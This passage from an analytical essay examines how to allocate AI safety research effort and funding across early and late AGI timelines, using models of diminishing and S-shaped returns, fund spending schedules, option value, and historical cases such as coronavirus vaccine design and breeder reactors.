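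If early-scenario work carries over fully and late-scenario work doesn't carry over at all, the ratio rises to 4.3. If the reverse is true, it falls to 0.77. If both carry over by half, it is 1.4, and if both carry over fully, the two kinds of work no longer differ.

Early-scenario work may carry over better than late-scenario work. Forethought notes that direct work for an early deadline builds a research community, which can move on to other problems if the deadline turns out to be late. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that switching from early-scenario plans to late-scenario ones is easier than the reverse, since people who find that the deadline is late have time to make a new plan. But early-scenario work can save time by taking shortcuts that limit its later use. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for an early deadline might make assumptions about what kind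 of AI would be built, so that they have at least some cases solved. If those assumptions are wrong, much of that work loses its value.

He leaned towards a portfolio of separate efforts for the two scenarios rather than a single strategy that handles both well. In the running example, however, a year of work that is fully useful in both scenarios is worth 0.041 percentage points, the sum of the two specialized values. To match it, work that helps only in the early scenario has to be 1.4 times as effective there, and work that helps only in the late scenario has to be 3.5 times as effective. Specializing in the early scenario is therefore fairly easy to justify, but specializing in the late one is much harder.

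### Work that will probably look wasted

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally do too little work for early scenarios. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI arrives soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will eventually understand the subject better and conclude that the chance was always far below 1%, perhaps effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will very likely look wasted afterwards.

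An effort can be wasted without having been a mistake. If someone had started planning to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 3.1%, the work would have looked foolish within two weeks. The plan should still be judged by that estimate, which was reasonable given the observations available at the time.

People also like problems to be close and concrete, which pushes them toward work for early deadlines. Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger, but he had no data on either. The fear should also weaken as the early scenario becomes more likely, because someone who prepares for an event with a 50% chance is as likely to look wise as foolish.

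If people do avoid early-scenario work for this reason, less of it gets done and each extra unit is worth more. But this is only because the avoidance reduces the total effort that the early scenario receives. A researcher who has already allowed for it when estimating that total shouldn't count it again as a separate reason to favour the early scenario.

Cotton-Barratt saw one danger in correcting for this tendency. If early-scenario work grew so large that it gave the impression its supporters were sure AI was coming soon, they could lose credibility when it didn't arrive, and it might then be harder to get attention for the late scenario. He thought people could guard against this, presumably by being clear that they were preparing for an unlikely event.

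### Early-scenario work now, late-scenario work later

A simpler argument for early-scenario work is that only people working today can prepare for an early deadline. Others can prepare for a late one after the early date has passed, and that preparation won't be needed if the early deadline arrives.

This argument also depends on diminishing returns. If returns were linear, a year of late-scenario work done now would add its full value to whatever people did later, and in the running example it would be worth four times as much as a year of early-scenario work. The fact that others could do similar work later is a reason to leave it to them only because their work will make each extra unit less valuable.

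If returns are logarithmic, work helps in only one scenario, and the range of possible difficulties is the same in both, the best plan gives each scenario a share of all the work, present and future, equal to its probability. The early scenario's whole share has to be done before the early deadline. For example, if a team of constant size works for 30 years and the early scenario has a 20% chance, that scenario should get six team-years, which is 60% of the first decade's work.

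If the field grows as in the running example, the early scenario's fair share would be 200 of the 1,000 researcher-years, but people will do only 100 in the first decade. All 100 should go to the early scenario. Using them there instead of on the late scenario raises the chance of success from 0% to 33% if the deadline is early, and lowers it from 66.7% to 65.1% if the deadline is late. The overall chance of success is then 59%, compared with 55% if the first decade's work is divided in proportion to the probabilities, with 20 researcher-years for the early scenario and 80 for the late one.

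Funders can save money for later, but researchers can't save their time. A funder who spends nothing on the early scenario will therefore have more to spend on the late one. In the running example, early-scenario work is worth 2.5 times as much as late-scenario work, and the funder can wait until just before year 10 to pay for the former or just before year 30 to pay for the latter. Saving for the late scenario is better if the money grows by more than 4.7% a year relative to the cost of research. So a funder with good investments may reasonably choose the late scenario while researchers concentrate on the early one.

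Another comment on Ord's essay pointed out that planned work may never happen, because a movement might disband or its members might lose interest first. If that is a serious possibility, the late scenario may receive very little effort, and doing some work on it now is worth much more when judged by the average of 1/effort than by the expected total effort.

Some late-scenario work also takes a long time. A project that takes 25 years has to start by year 5 of the running example, so it can't wait until year 10 to see whether the early deadline arrives. Cotton-Barratt's example was encouraging more people to consider careers in AI safety, which could take decades to have an effect. Forethought mentions support for politicians in junior offices, who may later rise to more influential ones, and Delaney adds some kinds of international agreement. Such projects compete with early-scenario work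 for today's effort. To be the better choice in the running example, they have to be more than 2.5 times as effective per researcher-year as ordinary late-scenario work. Any parts of them that take less time can wait until after the early deadline.

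## When small efforts achieve almost nothing: S-shaped returns and the spending of a fund

The case for early-scenario work has so far depended on not knowing the order of magnitude of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt built his models for that situation and advised anyone with a better idea of the difficulty to model it directly. That can reverse the conclusion, because someone who is fairly sure a problem is hard will expect a small amount of work to achieve almost nothing.

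### A problem of roughly known difficulty

Suppose people think that the problem in the running example will take about 1,000 researcher-years, give or take some factor. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, describes this belief with two numbers. One is the median, here 1,000. The other is σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the difficulty, which measures how unsure people are. If σ is 1, there is a 90% chance that the difficulty lies between about 190 and 5,200 researcher-years. If σ is 2, the range is 37 to 27,000. The chance of success and the marginal value are

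chance of success by effort z = Φ( ln(z/1,000) / σ )

marginal value at z = φ( ln(z/1,000) / σ ) / (σ · z)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point.

These returns are S-shaped: small at first, then steep, then small again. With σ = 1, the marginal value rises until total effort reaches 368 researcher-years, then falls. With σ = 2, it peaks at only 18 researcher-years, so returns diminish over almost the whole range that matters. The table compares two ways to use an extra researcher-year. One helps only in the early scenario, which has a 20% chance and receives 100 researcher-years. The other helps only in the late scenario, which has an 80% chance and receives 1,000.

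| Belief about difficulty | Success by 100 | Success by 1,000 | Value if aimed early (percentage points) | Value if aimed late (percentage points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1% | 50% | 0.0056 | 0.032 | Late, by 5.7 to 1 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 12% | 50% | 0.021 | 0.016 | Early, by 1.3 to 1 |
| Log-uniform, 10 to 10,000 | 33% | 67% | 0.029 | 0.012 | Early, by 2.5 to 1 |

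For any σ, the ratio in this example is

early ÷ late = 2.5 × e^(−2.65/σ²)

The 2.5 is the answer under logarithmic returns. The other factor is a penalty for the early total being so far below the median difficulty, and it shrinks as people become less sure of that median. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when σ is 1.7, which puts half of the probability in the tenfold range from 316 to 3,160. So in this example, people should favour the late scenario if they are more than 50% sure that the difficulty is in that range. Someone who just passes Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, with no more than 30% of the probability in any tenfold range, has a σ of about 3 and should favour the early scenario by 1.9 to 1.

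The result depends as much on the median as on the spread. With σ = 1, early-scenario work would be ahead by 2.5 to 1 if the median were 316 researcher-years, but late-scenario work would be ahead by 80 to 1 if the median were 3,160.

Roughly knowing the difficulty also weakens the argument for working now on things that help in both scenarios. With a median of 1,000 and σ = 1, a researcher-year now is worth 1.18 times as much as one after year 10, compared with 3.5 times as much under the log-uniform distribution.

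These figures are for one extra researcher-year. A large funder can do better in the early scenario, because 500 extra researcher-years would reach the steep part of the curve. With σ = 1, they would raise the chance of success from 1% to 30% if the deadline is early, and from 50% to 66% if it is late. After weighting by probability, late-scenario work is still worth more, but by 2.1 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1.

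This can create a coordination problem. If the two scenarios were equally likely, one extra researcher-year would do 1.4 times as much good in the late scenario, but 500 extra researcher-years together would do 1.9 times as much good in the early one. If 500 researchers each considered only their own year of work, they would all choose the late scenario, even though they would achieve more by all choosing the early one.

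### Betting on scenarios that can still be won

Some people argue that planners should concentrate on futures in which success is possible. *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, for example, gives a 70% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years and assumes that it will cause human extinction unless people have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The author nevertheless plans as if AGI were about 30 years away, reasoning that in most futures where alignment succeeds, people will have gained extra time, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI system to help negotiate a delay. The author still considers the work urgent, because somebody has to bring about that delay.

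This reasoning is partly right. If 100 researcher-years give only a 1% chance of success and one more year barely changes that, preparing for the early scenario gains little. But weighting futures by how often they end in success goes too far, because extra work also changes little when success is nearly certain. A reply to the post compares the decision to voting, where a vote matters most in a close election. On this view, people should focus on futures that could go either way, because their work can change the outcome there.

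The table below shows how much the two weightings differ in the running example. The middle column gives the probability that the deadline was early, given that the problem was solved in time. The last column gives the early scenario's share of the value of an extra researcher-year that helps in both scenarios.

| Belief about difficulty | Weight on the early scenario, given success | Share of marginal value from the early scenario |
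|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 6% | 56% |
| Log-uniform | 11% | 71% |

Someone who planned for the futures that end well would give the early scenario far too little weight in all three cases. With σ = 2, they would nearly ignore it, even though it accounts for more than half of the value of the work.

How close the chance of success is to 50% is a better guide, but it isn't exact. If the effort needed follows a lognormal distribution, a 1% rise in total effort does the most good when the chance of success is 50%. One more researcher-year does the most good earlier, when total effort is smaller and a year is a larger percentage of it. With σ = 1, that point comes at a 16% chance of success.

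A more serious objection is that writing off the early scenario requires knowing how difficult the problem is. Imagine three advisers who are each fairly confident, with σ = 1, but put the median at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. The second and third would tell a planner to aim at the late scenario, the third by more than 1,000 to 1. But a planner who trusts all three equally should aim at the early scenario, by 2.3 to 1, which is almost the log-uniform answer. About 93% of the value of early-scenario work comes from the possibility that the most optimistic adviser is right. If that adviser is wrong, the early work will achieve little, but the planner would lose more by skipping it if the adviser is right.

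Betting on the late scenario is therefore most reasonable when there is direct evidence that a small effort can't succeed, such as a large amount of routine work that everyone agrees is necessary. An expert's confident estimate is weaker evidence if other experts are equally confident in different estimates.

### A fund that can grow

A fund can also respond to S-shaped returns by saving until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice in 2022 for a single fund that pays for all work on AI safety. Each year the fund can spend money on research, on influence over AI developers, or on neither. With their best guesses for most of the inputs, and money measured in millions of dollars, the three quantities grow at the following yearly rates:

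money: r · M − x − y

research: x^0.3 − 0.03 · R

influence: c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25 · I

M is the money left, R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The fund spends x a year on research and y on influence. Its investments earn r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years and fades much faster than research. The rising price of influence is captured by c. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

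Because the exponents are below 1, a fund produces less research when it is spent quickly. With an exponent of 0.3, $100 million spent evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year, ignoring any research that becomes outdated. A fund that saves everything for a short burst at the end would waste most of its money.

Research and influence combine into a single number, *preparedness*, in which each can only partly replace the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given time is a logistic function of preparedness S at that time:

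chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l · (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at S₀ and is steeper when l is larger. The fund aims to maximize the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates. Each year counts for 2% less than the year before, to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

A dollar spent today affects every later year, so the solution has to be a whole path of spending. Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, which works out, at every moment, how much one more unit of each stock would add to the final result. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar kept in the fund are all worth the same. They solved the equations numerically and warned that their method doesn't always find the best path.

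### How much the fund should spend

Cook and Corlouer considered three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard. They also made the curve flatter in the harder cases. Raising the chance to 50% therefore takes 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium and 64 in the hard.

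The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for three median dates of arrival. Where the paper gives different averages in different places, the table shows the range.

| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Greater difficulty raises the best spending rate if AGI will probably come soon and lowers it if AGI is further away. With a median AGI date of 2030, the fund has little time to grow, so a harder problem calls for spending more of what it already has. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the fund can save now and try to reach the steep part of the curve later.

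According to Cook and Corlouer, AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year at the time. The next table shows how much the best schedule would improve the chance of success compared with always spending 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a 30% chance to 33%.

| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
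|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The paper's summary puts these gains at 15% to 50%, which doesn't match its table. The gain is small in the hard case with a median of 2030, even though the best spending rate there is furthest from 4%. This is probably because even very fast spending doesn't get the fund past the flat early part of the curve before AGI arrives.

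A fund that spends exactly what its investments earn each year, so that its capital stays level, does nearly as well as one that follows the best schedule. The best schedule usually improves the chance of success by only 5% to 15%, which is 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points when that chance is about 30%.

A later addition to the study weakens the case for the high rates. The tables treat each input as known, but when Cook ran a simulation in which almost all of them were uncertain, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples and allowed for some spending after a warning, an allowance Cook expected to lower the recommended rate. They still support spending more than funders did in 2022, but not 20% or 30% a year.

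### Starting capital

A richer fund should spend a larger share of its money each year. It can go straight for the steep part of the curve, while a poorer one has to save first. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting fund of $4 billion and then varied it:

| Starting capital, as a multiple of $4 billion | Chance of success, after discounting |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 21.9% |
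| 1 | 31.7% |
| 1.5 | 38.6% |
| 10 | 66.8% |

The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, but over this range each extra dollar adds less to it than the one before, and the first half of the $4 billion adds far more than the second half. The main reason is that the exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 make the first dollars spent each year the most productive, which outweighs the increasing returns to preparedness. Returns still diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic rule, since increasing the capital tenfold, from a tenth of its starting level to the full amount, adds 22 percentage points, and increasing it tenfold again adds 35. An S-shaped success curve therefore doesn't by itself make small donations to such a fund useless.

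### The effect of a warning

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In relative terms, the chance of success is 36% higher if the fund gets six months' notice and can spend a tenth of its remaining money in that time, and 56% higher if it gets a year's notice and can spend a fifth.

In the model, a warning raises the best rate of early spending, although one might expect it to be a reason to save money for when it comes. Cook and Corlouer found this surprising and suggested that a warning works like extra starting capital.

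Their inputs suggest another reason, which is that extra money barely speeds up research during the warning period, but doubling the stock of existing research speeds it up by 23%. So the best way to prepare for the warning is to do research beforehand, and a fund loses almost nothing by having only a little money left when the warning comes.

The figures of 36% and 56% are fragile because the equations use a different exponent for the warning period without a conversion factor, which makes the value of last-minute spending depend on the unit of money. At $800 million a year, the spending term for research during a warning is 19% of its usual size if the user enters money in millions of dollars, but 6% larger than usual if in billions. The choice of unit is arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The results without a warning don't have this problem.

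### When to save for a late arrival

If AGI will probably come soon, saving for the chance that it comes late is rarely the best choice in the model. Cook and Corlouer found an exception with a median arrival of 2030 and a chance of success in 2022 of only 0.1%. The curve at 0.1% is about 250 times flatter than at its steepest. Spending before 2030 would achieve almost nothing, but the fund could reach the steep part within a few decades if AGI took that long.

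Saving also required a low discount rate (0.5% a year in the example). Influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. Otherwise, the fund would save money while losing the ability to use it. If no amount of spending this century could reach the steep part of the curve, there would be nothing to save for, and steadier spending would be best.

Conversely, even with a median deadline of 2050, the best plan may be to spend heavily at once if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence will soon become much more expensive. The reasoning is the same as for betting on winnable scenarios, since the money is spent while the fund can still afford enough influence to make a difference.

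Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model, in which a community builds up skills, contacts, trust and money and can use them up on direct work. Direct work loses about 39% of its value each year. If the median arrival is 2040 or 2050, the community should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity each year at first. With a median of 2030, it should use 5% to 10%. In every case, direct work is most intense after the single most likely year of arrival, because at that point the community's capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling.

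### What a better forecast is worth

The best schedule depends so much on when AGI arrives that a funder might pay for better forecasts before deciding how much to spend. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate what those forecasts would be worth. The funder is unsure whether to believe a short forecast (median 2027) or a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus (median 2039). The study measures the value of a better forecast as the improvement from switching to the schedule that suits the funder's new beliefs.

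Cook's summary seems to reverse the gains from two changes of forecast. It gives a 40% gain for a funder who goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and 20% for the opposite change. In the rest of the study, moving to the medium forecast brings the larger gain. The worked example gives 35% for that move and 20% for moving to the short forecast, and Cook concludes that people who are wrongly confident of an early arrival have the most to gain. Their mistake is costly because the fund spends money that could have grown for decades.

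A shift of less than ten percentage points between the two forecasts has almost no effect on the result, and even going from 40% to 60% makes little difference. A funder who takes both forecasts seriously already has a schedule that works fairly well in either case. Forecasting research is therefore most useful to people who are nearly certain and might be wrong, though they are the least likely to think they need it.

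### A simpler model with lower rates

Dickens reached lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, using a model in which donors decide every ten years how much to spend. Both the arrival date of AGI and the amount of research needed follow lognormal distributions. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, the donors gain a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. If not, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

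| Median time until AGI | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Rises to a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

As in the larger model, an earlier deadline calls for faster spending. The rates are lower partly because Dickens gave value to money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier version without this feature, the share spent each decade was much larger, and under some conditions all the money was spent at once. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value, which raises their rates. Which assumption is right depends on whether donors have other good uses for money and whether money will still matter after AGI.

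Dickens also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which is why doing nothing for 50 years can be the best plan in the model. If a sudden rise in spending wasted most of the money, as it does in Cook and Corlouer's equations, donors would have a reason to start earlier and build up gradually. Dickens acknowledged that the assumption is false and offered the model as a check on the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending, not as a source of exact spending rates.

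### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's inputs date from October 2022. They started from an estimate that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, held $32.3 billion, and assumed that roughly 15% would go to AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their table, halving the starting capital lowers the chance of success from 32% to 22%.

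In January 2026, Forethought expected people working on AI safety to be fairly rich by the end of 2027 because of their investments in AI companies. It doubted that they could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by then, since new projects and new researchers take time to become productive. It therefore judged that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover would have more leverage if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than by 2027. It thought researchers who could start at once would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario.

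Forecasts have mostly moved earlier as well, so a median of 2030 no longer looks extreme. In the model, both more money and an earlier deadline raise the best rate of spending. But the model doesn't limit the number of good projects, and it keeps the returns to spending constant over time. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged this weakness, since funders in 2022 already lacked projects worth paying for and staff to assess them. If that shortage is worse now, a funder who followed the recommended percentages might have to pay for projects that do no good.

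The model also has about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending as little as five minutes on some of them. A user today would need to replace most of these guesses, which would change the recommended rates.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's greatest weakness was how poorly it deals with research the fund doesn't pay for. They reasoned that the fund can ignore such research if there is little of it, and that the fund's own spending hardly matters if there is a lot. With S-shaped returns, there is also a middle case, where other people's work makes the fund's work more valuable. In the running example with σ = 1, if others raised the early scenario's total from 100 to 368 researcher-years, one more researcher-year there would do 2.3 times as much good. Beyond 368, further work by others would make the fund's contribution less valuable.

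## How likely early work is to be relevant

The fund model uses a single guess for how quickly early research loses value. At Cook and Corlouer's best guess of 3% a year, a piece of work keeps about 55% of its value after 20 years, but at 20% a year, the top of their range, it keeps less than 2%. Breaking the guess into parts makes it easier to check.

### The parts of relevance

Relevance compares the value of work done now with that of the same work done just before the deadline, and it depends on several conditions. Suppose a laboratory starts designing a vaccine today for a pandemic that may be decades away. The work pays off only if a pandemic comes, the pathogen belongs to the family of viruses the laboratory chose, the design works against it, and nobody would have produced the same design anyway. A laboratory that starts when the first cases appear has better odds on every count,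 but it can still fail. With invented figures, each conditional on the rows above it:

| Condition | Work done now | Work done just before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arises | 80% | 100% |
| It takes the expected form | 60% | 95% |
| The approach fits | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody would have done the work anyway | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 17% | 68% |

The relevance of the early work is 17% divided by 68%, or 25%. Using the 17% alone would understate it, because late work can be misdirected too.

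Some of these factors may already be in a planner's other estimates. A planner who has already multiplied by the probability that the problem arises should leave out the top row. Leaving it out raises relevance to 31%. The marginal value of effort already accounts for other people's work on the problem, so the bottom row should cover only work that people would do for other reasons, such as a drug company finding the same design while working on a different disease.

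Misdirected work usually still has some value. If work on the wrong form of the problem or with the wrong approach is worth a quarter as much as well-aimed work, relevance rises from 31% to 42%.

In the running example, where the problem is certain to arise, a researcher-year now is worth 3.5 times as much as one after year 10 under logarithmic returns. Early work can therefore be much less likely to be relevant and still be the better choice. It breaks even at a 29% chance of being relevant, if that chance is the same in both scenarios and the later work is done just before year 30. At 31%, working now is better by only 7%.

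### Nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are *nearsighted* about time. The further away a problem is, the less they know about its form, its likelihood and what would help. In his example, a researcher spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that AI was not the most important risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord concluded that, other things being equal, a unit of work is worth more the later it is done.

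Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He gave no data for this figure, but it doesn't require extreme pessimism, since four independent conditions that each have a 56% chance of holding will all hold only about a tenth of the time. His figure also accounts for better tools being available later, which is a separate reason to wait.

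If work becomes ten times as valuable over 20 years, its value grows by ln(10)/20, or about 11.5% a year. Based on expert surveys, Ord expected in 2014 that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold rise is only about 9.2% a year over 25 years, or 6.6% a year over 35.

Waiting is justified only if this rate exceeds a threshold. With a 5% hazard and total effort growing by 10% a year, the threshold was 15% under logarithmic returns, 10% under square-root returns and 5% under linear returns. A rate of 11.5% therefore justifies waiting under square-root and linear returns but not under logarithmic returns, so even a tenfold loss of value isn't always enough reason to wait.

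The rule also assumes that work improves with the calendar, whether or not the deadline is getting closer. Nearsightedness could work like this if people steadily learn more about a problem. But Ord compared it to seeing an object at a distance, which suggests that relevance depends on how near the deadline is. In the running example, with logarithmic returns and the same 11.5% a year, the two readings give opposite advice:

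| What relevance depends on | Better time to work | Advantage over the other time |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar year | Just before year 30 | 2.9 times |
| The time left until the deadline | Just before year 10 | 2.6 times |

If relevance depends only on the time left before the deadline, a constant hazard rate removes this reason to wait. The expected time left stays the same until the deadline arrives, so waiting does not make the problem easier to see.

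### The value of waiting for information

Economists have a more general account of why people might wait. If a choice can't be undone and new information might change it, keeping the choice open is worth something. They call this the *option value* of waiting:

option value = expected value of choosing after the information arrives − expected value of the best choice now

Any loss from the delay itself has to be subtracted separately.

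Suppose a researcher can spend a year on approach A, which has a 60% chance of being right, or on approach B, which is right if A is wrong. The wrong approach achieves nothing. If the researcher chooses now, the best choice is A, with an expected value of 0.6 of a year spent on the right approach. Finding out first which approach is right would secure the full year's value, so the option value is 0.4. Information that can't change the choice has no such value. For example, the researcher would still choose A after a report that could move its chance to 55% or 90%.

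Whether to wait depends on when the answer comes. If it comes in year 5 of the running example, waiting loses nothing, because the deadline can't fall before year 10. If it comes just after year 10, waiting keeps only 29% of the value of a well-aimed year under logarithmic returns, so the researcher should take the 60% chance now. Under linear returns, waiting keeps 80% and is the better choice.

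People usually argue for waiting because a year spent on the wrong approach can't be recovered. That is also true of a year in which nobody works on the problem, and if the deadline comes early, waiting may be the more serious mistake.

Option value disappears if the answer arrives only with the deadline, because the researcher then learns which approach was right too late to use it. The 60% chance is then the best available. A partial answer can still help if people can finish quickly once they have it, which is a reason to do beforehand whatever work doesn't depend on the answer.

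Waiting is also useless if the answer comes only from doing the research. After ten years of waiting, A still has a 60% chance of being right. But if a tenth of a year's work would show which approach is right, the researcher could run that test and spend the rest of the year on the right one, getting 0.9 of a year's value. Someone else might run the test, in which case waiting would work, but if everyone waits, nobody will learn which approach is right.

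### Learning by doing the work

In a comment on the EA Forum's copy of the Global Priorities Project essay, a reader objected that concrete research teaches things that no amount of abstract theorizing can. The reader compared this to agile software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next, without a grand plan. The reader also thought that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it.

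Ord had already accepted much of this. His essay allows for some early specialist research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to study, and to give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. But he valued this research for its effect on later work. The reader replied that somebody eventually has to do the research itself, and that exploratory work isn't wasted if people publish it and don't stay too long on one narrow question.

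The two views can lead to different choices of project. Suppose one exploratory researcher-year has a relevance of 25%, so its direct value is a quarter of a well-aimed year. If it also raises the relevance of the next 100 researcher-years from 25% to 28%, it adds the equivalent of three well-aimed years, 12 times its direct value. If only five researcher-years follow, it adds 0.15 of a well-aimed year, less than its direct value. An exploratory project is therefore most useful early in a field that will grow, if later researchers read the results and can still change direction.

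In a later note, Ord also accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument that early research is a hedge against an early deadline, and said the effect can be large. This argument is about how much a relevant unit of work is worth, not how likely the work is to be relevant.

### A vaccine design finished before its virus appeared

Research on coronavirus vaccines is an example of early work that stayed relevant although researchers were mistaken about the form the problem would take. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, was first identified in people in 2012. The virus enters cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it presents the spike to the immune system in its original shape, but the protein is unstable. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, published in 2017,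 describes a way to hold it in that shape. According to *Proscan*, the method replaces two neighbouring building blocks of the protein with proline, a stiffer one.

On 10 January 2020, scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, report that within 24 hours they had made the same two proline changes to its spike on a computer, without any new experiments to check them. Production of the vaccine for human trials began within five days, and the first trial began on 16 March, 66 days after the release. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines use this two-proline design.

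The researchers had chosen MERS as a *prototype pathogen*, a virus whose study should help with its relatives. They had found that the two changes also stabilized the spikes of two other coronaviruses, and that an mRNA vaccine, which gives cells instructions for making the protein, protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. This prepared them for a related virus, though they couldn't know which one would cause a pandemic. There is still no safe and effective vaccine for MERS itself, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine elicits robust and protective neutralizing antibody responses* (2026).

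Waiting would have given researchers better information, since the structure of the new virus's spike later helped them find four more proline changes that made it even more stable. But they had used the original two changes to determine that structure, so the early work also made the later improvement possible.

It is hard to say how much time the early design saved. Corbett and colleagues developed the vaccine themselves and don't estimate how long development would have taken without the MERS research. Some of the speed came from mRNA technology, which people could have used with other designs. Making the cell lines and clinical-grade protein for a conventional protein vaccine typically takes more than a year, while making mRNA takes weeks.

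### Breeder reactors and the uranium shortage

Breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, were meant to address a shortage of cheap uranium that largely failed to arise. American scientists proposed them during the Second World War. In December 1951, an experimental breeder in Idaho became the first nuclear plant to generate electricity, lighting four bulbs. Governments expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run out, and a 1969 US study assumed that commercial breeders would be on sale by 1984.

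*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) traces what went wrong with breeder reactors. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to supply four times the electricity the country used that year. Actual capacity was about 100 gigawatts. Uranium was also far more plentiful than expected. Congress ended the main American demonstration project in 1983, and in 2010 there were still no commercial breeders anywhere.

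Sodium-cooled demonstration breeder reactors also typically cost more than twice as much per unit of capacity as water-cooled reactors, and leaks and fires kept some of them shut for long periods. The early designs might therefore not have been worthwhile even if uranium had become scarce. Rich countries with breeder programmes reported spending about $50 billion (in 2007 dollars) on all nuclear fission research. Only part of this went to breeders, although France's reported spending was clearly too low.

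Some of the breeder research remained useful. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* credits two American test reactors with much of the country's knowledge of fast reactors, the broader class that includes most breeders. Construction of a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming began on 23 April 2026, according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction*. India has little uranium and still wants breeders for their original purpose. Down To Earth's *One step closer* reports that India's 500-megawatt prototype first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, 22 years after construction began and 16 years late. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the 2010 history, disagreed with the history's pessimism about the future of breeders. The research lost much of its relevance for the date and purpose American planners had in mind, but it may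 become more relevant again later.

Waiting would have helped more with breeder reactors than with vaccines. People could have learned whether a uranium shortage was coming by tracking electricity demand and uranium exploration, without building a breeder. They had to build reactors to learn how reliable breeders were, but small test reactors could provide some of that information without a commitment to commercial plants. With COVID-19, researchers could identify the virus only after the outbreak had begun.

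### Why chosen cases can't establish a rate

These two cases show that early work can keep its value or lose much of it, but they don't show how often either happens. The vaccine research is famous because a coronavirus caused the next pandemic. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other families of viruses known to infect people. If researchers had done equally good work on all 25 families, only the coronavirus work would have become famous in 2020. Historians also write about large failures such as breeder reactors, but usually not about small projects that came to nothing.

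AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for specific efforts against severe, complex and unfamiliar problems, made decades in advance with little feedback or support from other scientists. It found no clear example, though six cases seemed worth further study. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, which came from web searches, colleagues and a bounty for suggestions. The closest match was one the group already knew, the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to limit the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction, and he later persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

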